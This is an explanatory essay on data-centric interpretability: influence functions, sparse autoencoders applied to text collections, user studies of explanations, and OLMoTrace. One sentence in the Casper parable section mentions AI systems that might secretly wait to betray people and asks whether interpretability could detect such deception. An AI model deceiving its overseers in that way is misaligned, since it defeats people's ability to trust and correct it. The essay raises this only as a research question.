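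The influential examples answer an unusual question. Given two datasets $D$ and $D'$, which $K$ rows of $D'$ would have to go for the same columns to matter equally in both? To answer it, Babbar and colleagues first need the importance of a column in a dataset, as opposed to its importance in one model. They consider all the decision trees that predict almost as well as the best one, known as the Rashomon set:

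$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{f : \ell(f, D) \leq \min_{f'} \ell(f', D) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, including a penalty for complicated trees, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. They resample the dataset $B$ times, find the Rashomon set for each resample $D_i$, and average the SHAP scores $\phi$ of each row over all the trees:

$$\phi(x, y, D) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}(D_i)|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{R}(D_i)} \phi(f, x, y)$$

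Averaging these scores over all rows gives the importance of each column in the dataset.

This average can be wrong about every model in it. Suppose two trees predict default equally well, one from the length of the credit history and the other from the age of the oldest account. For one applicant, the first tree's scores for the two columns are 0.2 and 0, and the second tree's are 0 and 0.2. The average is 0.1 for each. This is a reasonable description of the data, since either column carries the information. But if the bank uses the first tree, it's a false explanation of why the bank refused the applicant, because that tree doesn't use the age of the oldest account.

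Next, Babbar and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict from a row's scores which dataset the row came from. They apply Koh and Liang's influence formula to this regression and pick the rows of $D'$ that help it most. Without those rows, the two sets of scores should be harder to tell apart. The same formula could be used to explain Bob's refusal, but here it is applied to a model that serves only to compare two datasets and makes no decisions about anybody.

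One case study split a public collection of credit reports by a risk score from an outside agency. The 50 influential examples come from the group with scores above 70.

| Group | People | Defaulted | Average length of credit history (months) | Accounts never delinquent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 or below | 5,312 | 67% | 67 | 91.0% |
| Score above 70 | 4,559 | 26% | 87 | 97.1% |
| Influential examples | 50 | 88% | 107 | 99.2% |

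The 50 people have long credit histories and almost no missed payments, yet 44 of them defaulted. Babbar and colleagues conclude that these borrowers are a large part of the reason payment record, length of history and recent credit inquiries are unusually important in their group. This could be useful for a bank to know, since a loan officer would probably approve them without hesitation.

The case also shows how easily such an account can go wrong. Babbar and colleagues call the group above 70 "high risk", but its members defaulted much less often than the others, so a higher score apparently means a safer borrower. The dataset also stores a missing date for the last credit inquiry as −8, and one of the features whose importance changed most is whether that inquiry was at most 1.5 months ago. If the analysis left the −8 in place, it counted people with no known inquiry as having had a very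 recent one. The influential examples all have this missing value, so part of the finding may come from this coding.

Babbar and colleagues checked that the method is stable. When they resampled one dataset, the ranking of influential examples in the other barely changed (a rank correlation of about 0.9975 for the credit data). Removing a small share of rows brought the importances of the two datasets closer together, but removing more usually stopped narrowing the gap or widened it. Because they chose the rows for that effect, this result shows that the algorithm does what it was designed to do, not that its explanation is good. They acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to evaluate explanations of datasets.

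One suggested way to test an explanation of how datasets differ is to act on it and see whether the datasets become more alike. In a comparison of answers written by people and by ChatGPT, a language model labelled 93% of ChatGPT's answers as formal and 23% of the human ones. Using that label and four others, such as whether an answer shows a subjective opinion, a simple classifier could tell the two sources apart 85% of the time. After a model rewrote ChatGPT's answers to sound informal, the same classifier was right only 45% of the time. This is decent evidence that formality was a real difference, but weaker evidence that the texts had become alike. Only 10% of ChatGPT's answers were now formal, compared with 23% of the human ones, and a newly trained classifier might have learned to use that difference.

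### Sparse autoencoders as instruments

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to study language models, but the autoencoders leave out a lot of what a network computes. Since 2025, several groups have instead used them to study collections of text. In this work, the network only processes the texts, and its features label what the texts contain.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines and their click counts. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from a pretrained model, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists. They then use a regression that favours few features to select the ones that predict the outcome. A language model reads texts that activate each selected feature and describes what those texts have in common. Two of the resulting hypotheses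 are that headlines that mention surprise or shock get more clicks and that headlines that put a question to the reader get fewer.

The description might not match the feature, so Movva and colleagues derive a bound on how much this can matter. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active in a text and $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text fits the description. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, the predictiveness of the feature is the difference in average outcome, $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and likewise for the description. They prove that

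$$S(\hat Z) \geq S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose the feature is active in 5% of headlines, the description fits 5%, and the average outcome is 0.30 higher when the feature is active. If precision and recall are both 90%, the description must separate the outcomes by at least $0.30 - 0.10/0.95$, or about 0.19. If they are both 60%, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing.

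This method produced 60 hypotheses about headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 of them were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. The method was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. The hypotheses describe correlations, so making a headline more shocking might not bring it more clicks.

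Sparse autoencoders succeeded here even though simpler tools had matched or outperformed them in earlier evaluations. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes two of these. In one, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than ones built directly on the network's activations. In the other, prompting the model worked better, both for detecting a concept and for making a model express one. The paper argues that in these tasks someone names the concept in advance, whereas autoencoders have the advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they supply a long list of candidates to search.

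Peng and colleagues also explain why flaws in the features do less harm here. Once a hypothesis is in words, anyone can label the texts for it directly and test it without the autoencoder. A feature that misses half of the relevant headlines is a poor detector but can still lead to a true hypothesis. So a dictionary can work well for finding hypotheses even if it explains its network poorly. But passing the test only shows that a hypothesis is true of the headlines, not that the network uses the concept.

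In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) do not use an outcome. They run texts through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 autoencoder features in each text. Researchers usually train an autoencoder on the model they want to interpret, but here, they write, "we are interpreting data". They can therefore process all the texts with one model, even texts that other models wrote.

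For example, they compared the answers of ten language models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine. This method cost between an eighth and a half as much as asking a language model to read the answers and propose differences, and it found larger differences on average. An earlier post on the project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that three such comparisons took 3.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) with this method and 25.3 million with the language model. The saving comes mainly from reusing the features, whereas the language model has to read everything again for each comparison.

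They also looked for features that occur together surprisingly often, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

If two features appear in the same 10 of 1,000 texts and nowhere else, the score is 1. If one of them also appears in 90 other texts, the score is 0.5. Rare combinations can therefore score highly. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and the method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that was given the whole collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

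Search results also differed. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder features returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop. The evidence is more mixed for grouping texts. When Jiang and colleagues grouped solutions to school maths problems, ordinary embeddings sorted them by subject, such as money or time, and the autoencoder features sorted them by style of reasoning. But when a language model reassigned solutions using only the group descriptions, it put 55% to 75% of them back in their autoencoder groups, compared with over 90% for two of the three ordinary groups. The earlier post also reports that the features failed to recover known sentiment and emotion labels on tweets.

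What these methods can find depends on what the autoencoder learned, and Jiang and colleagues got their best search results on data that resembled its training text. Testing many features also produces false positives. At the usual 5% level, testing 65,536 features would produce about 3,300 of them in texts with no patterns. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), from economics, therefore generates many hypotheses and tests them with statistical methods designed for large numbers of hypotheses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can hold other variables fixed. Otherwise, a phrase associated with more clicks in sports news and fewer in politics could go unnoticed because the two effects cancel out.

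Researchers can also use the same tool to study a model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces software that takes features from a text classifier's own activations and ranks them by how they relate to its predictions and errors, whereas Movva and colleagues rank features by how they relate to real-world outcomes. Discriminant analysis changes in the same way when the classifier's decisions replace the repayment labels.

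### Where interpretability would end and statistics begin

Murdoch and colleagues restrict their definition of interpretability to knowledge that comes from a machine-learning model. This answers the objection that, if knowledge about data counts, all of exploratory statistics becomes interpretability and the term is too broad to be useful. They write that interpreting data, in the most general sense, means extracting information from it, which covers everything from the design of an experiment to the final charts and hardly differs from data science and applied statistics.

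The restriction does keep much of statistics out of interpretability, but it produces odd results. If the bank finds that large loans default more often, the finding counts as interpretability when an analyst reads it off a decision tree but as statistics when she reads it off a table of averages, although the bank has learned the same thing. This isn't absurd, since fields are sometimes divided by their tools. But the restriction also seems to exclude maps of raw columns, which many holders of this view want to include. Murdoch and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "model" for algorithms as well, which might allow PCA to count. It would then be hard to exclude linear regression, and with it much of statistics.

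The objection applies more strongly to Babbar and colleagues. They call their work an explainable AI framework, but they recommend first mapping the datasets, which they describe as exploratory data analysis. Their explanations differ from a bare distance between datasets in that people can understand them, but a statistician could fairly claim the same for a good scatter plot.

Jiang and colleagues define data-centric interpretability by its purpose, which is to understand models through their training data and outputs. A simple word count of a training set could therefore qualify, but a study of speeches in Congress would not. I find this the most defensible version of the view because it ties the study of data to a goal the rest of the field shares. Its drawback is that a pattern in the data is only a hypothesis about the model until somebody tests the model.

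Jiang and colleagues did this for Tulu-3, an open language model. In 10,000 examples from its training data, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The examples were maths problems whose answers contained "I hope it is correct", a phrase left over from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them. A language model that searched the same data missed the pattern. To test whether Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase, they wrote new prompts that varied the features one by one. It had, and it used the phrase especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different later training, never produced the phrase.

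## The view that usefulness matters more than the label

People who take this view judge every method by how much it helps someone do a task, such as repairing a model or deciding on a loan. For example, someone who wanted Tulu-3 to stop writing "I hope it is correct" could delete the phrase from the training data and retrain the model. The repair would be the same whether we called finding the phrase there interpretability or data analysis.

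The philosopher Maya Krishnan made the general argument in a 2020 paper, which Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. She begins by arguing that the word "interpretable" is vague. It roughly means that the people who use a system can understand it, but this doesn't settle whether they should understand the prediction, the inner workings behind it, or the justification for it. She also separates causes from justifications. A woman who explains her answer by describing how her neurons fired has given a cause but not a reason. Krishnan thinks that tracing an input's path through a neural network has the same defect.

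The distinction is awkward for influential examples too. In the earlier case, a clerical error marked retired borrowers as defaulters. A list of the mislabelled loans would explain why an applicant was refused, but it wouldn't justify the refusal and would, if anything, give the applicant good grounds for a complaint.

Krishnan mainly argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy, and that it is only one of several means. If the bank's executive worries that the classifier is unreliable for self-employed borrowers, she can compare its error rates for them and for everyone else, collect data on more of them, or send their applications to a loan officer. None of this requires an explanation of how the classifier reaches its decisions, and an executive who insists on one first may never think of the alternatives. Krishnan does not claim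 to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### Two ways to repair an image classifier

In 2015, users of a Google image-recognition service found that it often labelled black people as gorillas. Stephen Casper (2023) turned the incident into a parable in *EIS II*, a blog post about what interpretability is. Alice, a highly skilled researcher, analyses the network and finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces. She publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When somebody else edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts to classify many gorillas as people. A second researcher, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices a striking lack of black people, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. That mostly fixes the problem, without side effects.

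Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with any other technique for describing, evaluating or debugging a model. Such techniques might show that a model handles 85% of the data correctly, that it performs almost as well after 90% of its weights are removed, that its dataset has a bias which the model probably shares, or that a particular circuit of neurons is responsible for some behaviour. Casper accepts all of these as insights if they help. He once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method by which someone can better predict or describe something novel about a system, but he stopped caring about definitions. He quotes Krishnan, who complains that people who insist on an interpretation treat "one possible solution as the problem itself" and so consider too few other solutions.

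The parable proves less than it seems to, because Casper invented both Alice's failed edit and her colleague's successful repair. The mislabelled photographs were real, and so, according to Krishnan, was the lack of black people in the data. The story illustrates that examining the data can work better than analysing the neurons, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Even within the story, the gap in the data was only a plausible cause until the retrained model did better.

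A commenter on the post pointed out that, at least as of 2018, Google's solution was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. This supports Krishnan in one respect, since the company removed the offensive label without interpreting the network. But it also shows that a solution's usefulness depends on who you ask about. The change spared people an insult and Google a scandal, but it didn't help anyone searching for pictures of gorillas, and it presumably left the network as bad as before at telling the faces apart. Someone who judged only by whether the label had disappeared would have had no reason to prefer a better dataset.

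Another commenter defended Alice by comparing her work to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every way except their theoretical promise. Casper grants that work like hers could lead to more useful insights later. He is less willing to make an exception for AI systems that might secretly be waiting to betray people. He accepts that studying internal mechanisms seems well suited to detecting them, but replies that AI can do immense harm without deception and that other methods can help with deception too. Still, it is much less clear what to count in a dataset to find out whether a model will deceive than it is how to count the black faces in one.

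### What people ask to see

Judging training data attribution by its usefulness requires asking the people who might use it. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. Six developed models and four used them. None was familiar with training data attribution, although an earlier paper from the same group, *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), describes the reaction to the idea as positive overall. The model users generally had little interest in training data or no time to look at it. The developers already spent much of their time on data and often blamed it when a model went wrong.

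Nguyen and colleagues built a mock debugging tool and tried it on 31 people who had developed models. Each imagined working on two apps, one that recognizes birds and one that scores people's credit, and saw a mistake that a model had made. The tool listed the training examples relevant to the mistake, and the developer chose whether relevance meant the effect of removing the examples, changing their labels, or giving them ten times the weight. The developer also chose whether to measure the effect on the loss or on a probability, and whether to see one example or as many as ten.

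Most research on influence estimates how removing one training example changes the loss on one query, but none of the developers chose that combination. Across both apps, 64% of their choices were for ten examples, and none were for one. They disagreed much more about the action, with 39% of choices for extra weight, 38% for removal and 23% for new labels. Their choices depended on the problem they suspected. For instance, those who thought the training pictures weren't diverse enough often wanted to add more.

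The tool allowed at most ten, so some developers might have wanted more, or might just have moved the control to the end. A few tried all the settings and submitted the one that improved performance most, which fits Casper's emphasis on usefulness. But the study showed only what developers would like to see, and didn't test whether seeing it led them to the cause of the mistake.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, studied people who had no role in building the model. Their explanations described a system's training data as a whole, including how it was collected, which groups of people it covered and what errors it contained. They first interviewed 17 people, all of whom liked the idea, and then showed 27 others the explanations for four imaginary systems. The datasets for bail decisions and facial expressions had obvious defects, such as small samples and lopsided demographics,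 while those for university admissions and speaker recognition were fairly balanced. Median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. The fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28.

So the participants read the explanations and reacted sensibly to their contents, although five of the 27 said that the mere presence of an explanation raised their trust. Anik and Bunt could not check whether the participants' judgments were right, because the systems were hypothetical and some of the data was made up. One participant saw that most people in the admissions data were from Canada and assumed that the model would be biased towards Canadian students. He could have been right, but he was guessing from the data alone. The study also had no group that went without explanations, and it recorded participants' opinions instead of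 their behaviour. In a later position paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), Anik and Bunt warn that such explanations can do harm as well as good.

People who use explanation methods at work also tend to say the methods help. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and 32% said moderately. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or just assumed it. Among their goals, 59% named understanding patterns in data and 9% named compliance with regulations. Since 71% used feature attribution, a tool for explaining models, at least ten of the 34 must have used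 it partly to study data.

### Predicting what the model will do

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output is stricter than asking whether they like it, because people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test in person with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 responses. Some models predicted whether a film review was positive, and others predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

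A student first studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. She then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In a second version of the test, she saw an input and the model's output and had to predict the output for an altered version of that input. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases that the model got right and wrong so that a student couldn't score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

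They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, a form of feature attribution, approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of a few features. Anchor searches for a rule under which the model is very likely to make the same prediction. The decision-boundary method changes an input step by step until the prediction flips. The prototype method shows whichever of a small set of representative cases is most similar to the input, and the composite combines the other four. The table shows how much the students' percentage of correct predictions changed after they saw the explanations.

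| | Film reviews | Personal data | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The columns for film reviews and personal data contain the same responses as the columns for new and altered cases, grouped differently. Only two changes were statistically significant, LIME's on personal data and prototypes' on altered cases. Even these are uncertain, since the gain from prototypes could plausibly be between 1 and 18 points. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The students had also studied the examples twice by the end, which could account for some of the improvement.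 But many of the changes are close to zero, so the effect of practice was probably small.

The prototypes are also a special case, because they belong to the computation. Hase and Bansal built a separate neural network that scores each class $c$ by its closest prototype:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\|g(x) - p\|^2}$$

where $g(x)$ is the network's representation of the input and $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for the class. If the squared distance to the nearest high-income prototype is 0.5 and to the nearest low-income one is 2, the scores are 0.61 and 0.14, and the network predicts a high income. A student who sees the nearest prototype therefore sees something that the network used to reach its answer, as with a classifier that votes among past cases. She also saw scores for the features that mattered to the comparison. So the result doesn't carry over to a list of influential loans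 for an ordinary network, where the loans are part of the history and not of the computation.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well the explanations revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. The ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped with altered cases. Students rated the composite among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. Surveys of what users want may therefore not show what helps them, since a developer who asks for ten influential examples may understand the model no better once she has them.

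### Overruling a model and repairing it

A loan officer can see the classifier's output, so she usually needs to know when to overrule it rather than how to predict it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared feature scores with similar examples on two tasks of this sort, one using text and the other tabular data. Feature scores did not improve people's decisions compared with having no AI support, and led them to rely too much on wrong predictions. Similar examples reduced this overreliance and helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone. The analysis was exploratory, so I'd treat these results as suggestive.

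Examples might help here because they come with the model's prediction and often with the correct answer as well. Suppose the classifier would have refused four of the five past borrowers most similar to Bob, and three of those four repaid. The loan officer still doesn't know why the classifier refused Bob, but she has learned that it is unreliable for people like him, which is a good reason to look again at his application. For someone who cares about usefulness, that is a success, even if the five loans had no influence on the classifier.

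Feature attribution seems to have done better when students predicted a model's output from personal data, and worse when people had to decide whether to trust it. The tasks are different, so these results are compatible, but they make it hard to call one kind of method more useful in general. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* (2022) adds that most user studies evaluate only a few explanation methods, often chosen for their perceived popularity, and use default settings.

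Advocates of usefulness have even less evidence from users that a list of influential examples helps people repair models. None of the participants in these experiments changed a real model and showed that it had improved. The developers in Nguyen and colleagues' study came closest, but they chose among simulated changes. Koh and Liang traced a classifier's errors to the records of four children, but they had planted the fault and investigated it themselves. There may be few such experiments because machine-learning researchers rarely involve users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, and only 2% were about data attribution. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer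 interaction, where user studies are more common.

### When the bank owes someone a reason

Bob wants to know why the bank refused him, and in the United States the law entitles him to ask. Pedeferri agrees with much of Krishnan's argument but still wants explainability, partly to protect people's right to know how others make decisions about them. Treating an explanation as a means to an end doesn't fit this case well, because the bank owes Bob the explanation itself. Correcting its table of loans and training a fairer classifier next year would be useful, but wouldn't tell Bob why the bank refused him.

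An auditor who has to establish whether the classifier uses applicants' age is in a similar position. The bank might tell her that it found too few retired borrowers in its data, added more, and now refuses retired applicants no more often than others. The classifier could still use age, for example by marking retired applicants down when they ask for large loans and favouring them when they ask for small ones, while keeping their overall refusal rate no higher than that of other applicants. She can check this without opening up the network by changing only the age on some applications and seeing whether the output changes. A better view of the data can't replace testing the classifier.

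If usefulness were enough, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would also count as an explanation, because the highlights help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But if Bob were given them as the reason for his refusal, they would be a fabrication.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin also worries that the field has strayed from real problems. But she insists on distinguishing between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works, and for high-stakes decisions she wants models that people can understand in the first place. For example, the bank could use a short scorecard and let Bob add up the points himself. This still fits Krishnan's advice, since people who start by asking how to explain a classifier can overlook the option of replacing it.

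A defender of usefulness can reply that giving Bob a true reason is one more purpose a method can serve, and that we should judge methods by how well they do so. I think this is right, but faithfulness still matters, because a method serves that purpose only if what it reports about the classifier is true. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider explanations valuable only if the people concerned can understand them and act on them, but they also require any explanation that claims to reflect a model to be verifiably consistent with it. Three participants in Anik and Bunt's study, all with experience of machine learning, said after reading about the training data that they couldn't judge whether the systems were fair without knowing which factors affected the decisions.

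## Do retrieved examples belong to this output, and did they cause it?

A list of past loans gives Bob a true reason for his refusal only if it is specific to his case and the loans on it affected the classifier. The five loans nearest to his in the raw table are specific to him, but they may have had no effect on the refusal. A few badly mislabelled loans may have changed the classifier a great deal without explaining Bob's refusal in particular, because they affected every other applicant just as much.

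### When the same examples head many lists

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found in *RelatIF* that influence functions often return the same few training examples for very different queries. They trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and a small neural network on photographs of objects, then looked up the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 test images per model. These lookups returned only 2,704 different examples for the digits and 2,279 for the photographs. The examples also tended to be odd. The digit classifier gave their correct labels an average probability of only 17%, so training had mostly failed to fit them.

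Each of these examples headed only about four lists on average, so the images did not all get the same explanation. The overlap is much worse in a two-dimensional illustration from the same paper, where six unusual points head the list for every possible query.

This happens because an example that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so training on it moves the parameters a long way, and almost any query is somewhat sensitive to that movement. Suppose a model has two parameters. An outlier moves them by (10, 10), and two ordinary examples, A and B, move them by (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first query is sensitive only to the first parameter, and the second query only to the second. The influence scores for the first query are 10 for the outlier, 3 for A and 0 for B. For the second query they are 10, 0 and 3. The outlier ranks first for both queries, although only A and B distinguish them.

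Barshan and colleagues' remedy is to limit how far an example may move the model. By the influence formula, giving example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the parameters a distance of about $\epsilon\,\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\|$. If we allow every example the same total movement, the largest effect it can have on the query's loss is proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{I}(z, z_q)|}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\|}$$

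which they call relative influence. In the example with two parameters, we divide the outlier's scores by 14.1 and the others by 3. The outlier then scores 0.71 for both queries, while A scores 1 for the first query and B scores 1 for the second. A second version of the method limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters.

With the second version, the number of different top examples rose to 8,776 for the digits and 8,336 for the photographs. The lists also looked more sensible. One network, which predicts the language of a surname, had correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. For that prediction, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". Relative influence returned "Gasyukov", "Haryukov" and other Russian names ending in "kov".

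Barshan and colleagues also removed the top example for each of 100 digit images and retrained the classifier:

| How they chose the example | Average rise in the loss on the image | Change in the losses across the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, second version | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

Relative influence therefore kept about four fifths of the effect on the image and avoided more than nine tenths of the effect on everything else. The loss of about a fifth of the effect on the image is well within the margin of error.

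The ordinary scores may still be right. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 has the highest influence score for every output, and it does pull every output furthest. Relative influence would make all four numbers tie, because the model has only one parameter. An example that heads every list can be a true cause of every output, but it doesn't help explain why this output differs from the others. A bank could check for this problem by computing lists for a few dozen other applicants and seeing which loans recur.

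### Outliers that belong on the list

Sometimes the user needs to see the outlier. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AIDE* with a spam filter. They added 110 French messages to training data that had none, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. The filter learned that French messages are usually spam. A good explanation of why it blocked a new French message should list French spam among the examples that supported the decision and the 22 legitimate French messages among those that opposed it.

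With ordinary influence functions, 93% of the supporting examples were French spam and 91% of the opposing ones were French exceptions. With relative influence, the figures were only 59% and 25%. Two other planted rules gave similar results. Nematov and colleagues attribute the lower figures to relative influence penalizing examples with high losses, which the exceptions have because they contradict the rule. TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints, did about as badly as relative influence, and in a separate test it returned identical lists for dissimilar messages.

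Their own method, AIDE, first keeps only examples with unusually large positive or negative influence. From these it chooses a few that are also close to the query in the model's internal representations, with a bonus for variety. An outlier can stay on the list if it resembles the query. AIDE scored 99% and 90% on the French messages, and between 80% and 90% on the other two rules. The test probably favors AIDE somewhat, because closeness had four times the weight of influence in the final selection. French messages are presumably close to one another in the filter's representations, so a preference for close examples would find them regardless of influence.

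AIDE also sorts examples by whether they supported or opposed the prediction and by whether they have the same label as the query. For a picture of a fish that a network had classified as a dog, all the supporting pictures except those of fish had people in them, as did the fish pictures that opposed the prediction. Nematov and colleagues suspected that the network took people as a sign of a dog, and they found other fish pictures with people that it had also misclassified. The examples therefore led to a testable hypothesis about the model, which most lists of similar pictures don't provide.

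### Five versions of one example

The examples on a single list can also be nearly identical to each other. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose a set $S$ of examples that maximizes

$$\sum_{i \in S} I_i + \gamma R(S)$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of example $i$, $R(S)$ is larger when the chosen examples differ from each other, and $\gamma$ sets the price of similarity. On pictures of clothing, they gave up 10% of the total influence and got 50% more diversity.

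In a case about law students, they looked for the training records that did most to make a classifier's accuracy differ between men and women. The eight most influential records all belonged to students who had passed, seven of them men, mostly with poor test scores. The diverse set of eight included five women with high grades who had failed, a group missing from the first list.

Bhatt and colleagues then asked 20 people to draw the boundary between two classes after seeing a few training points. Those who saw ten diverse points drew boundaries very close to the model's (a cosine similarity of 0.99). With the ten most influential points, the similarity was 0.39, hardly better than the 0.33 for random points. The boundary was a straight line in two dimensions, an easy case for points spread over the whole plot.

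Less encouragingly, they also found that people rated a clothing classifier's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 after seeing its diverse examples and 2.6 after seeing its most influential ones. The classifier was apparently the same in both cases, so the difference in trust came from the choice of examples. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, diversity made the explanation more plausible, but the ratings don't show whether the explanation was also more faithful.

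Diverse examples also aren't necessarily specific to one output, since the same varied outliers could top the list for every output. Bhatt and colleagues note that their method would select diverse outliers if they were influential, whereas relative influence would not.

### Sources that agree with an output and data that shaped it

Retrieved examples may not have influenced the output, even if they are varied and specific to the query. This is especially easy to overlook with language models, because one can search for documents with the same content as the output.

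Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the word "attribution" for two things. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support what the model wrote, as a citation does. Contributive attribution finds training data that strongly influenced that output. If a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across, an astronomy page published after its training can corroborate the answer but can't have contributed to it. The mislabelled loans of retired borrowers, by contrast, contributed to refusals without supporting them.

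Both kinds fit a common scheme in which a function $v(z, s)$ scores how well a source $s$ accounts for a piece of output $z$. The list consists of the sources that score above some threshold, so it depends on which function one chooses and where one looks for sources. A simple function is exact match, which scores 1 if the source contains the output word for word and 0 otherwise. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a source that matches the output exactly and was also highly influential could count as evidence of memorization. One would have to establish the match and the influence separately.

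They argue that some uses need both kinds of attribution. A lawyer who drafts a document with a language model needs to know whether the draft complies with local law and which training documents the model borrowed from. Neither kind can replace the other. If a model's claim is false, for instance, a search for supporting sources does little to help correct the model.

### OLMoTrace

The best-known system for exact matching is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI. It works with the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all the training data of one model, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It has five steps:

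1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word, and the system drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. Keep the most unusual stretches. The system multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
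3. Fetch up to ten passages that contain each remaining stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. Here it compares each document with the user's prompt and the model's answer together.

Reading the whole corpus each time would make the first step too slow, so Liu and colleagues build an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Suppose an answer contains "the moon is made of cheese" and the corpus doesn't. The phrase would fall in the index between, for example, "the moon is made by" and "the moon is made of rock". One of these two neighbours must share the longest beginning with the phrase, so a single lookup shows that the longest match is "the moon is made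 of". The system does this lookup from every token of the answer in parallel.

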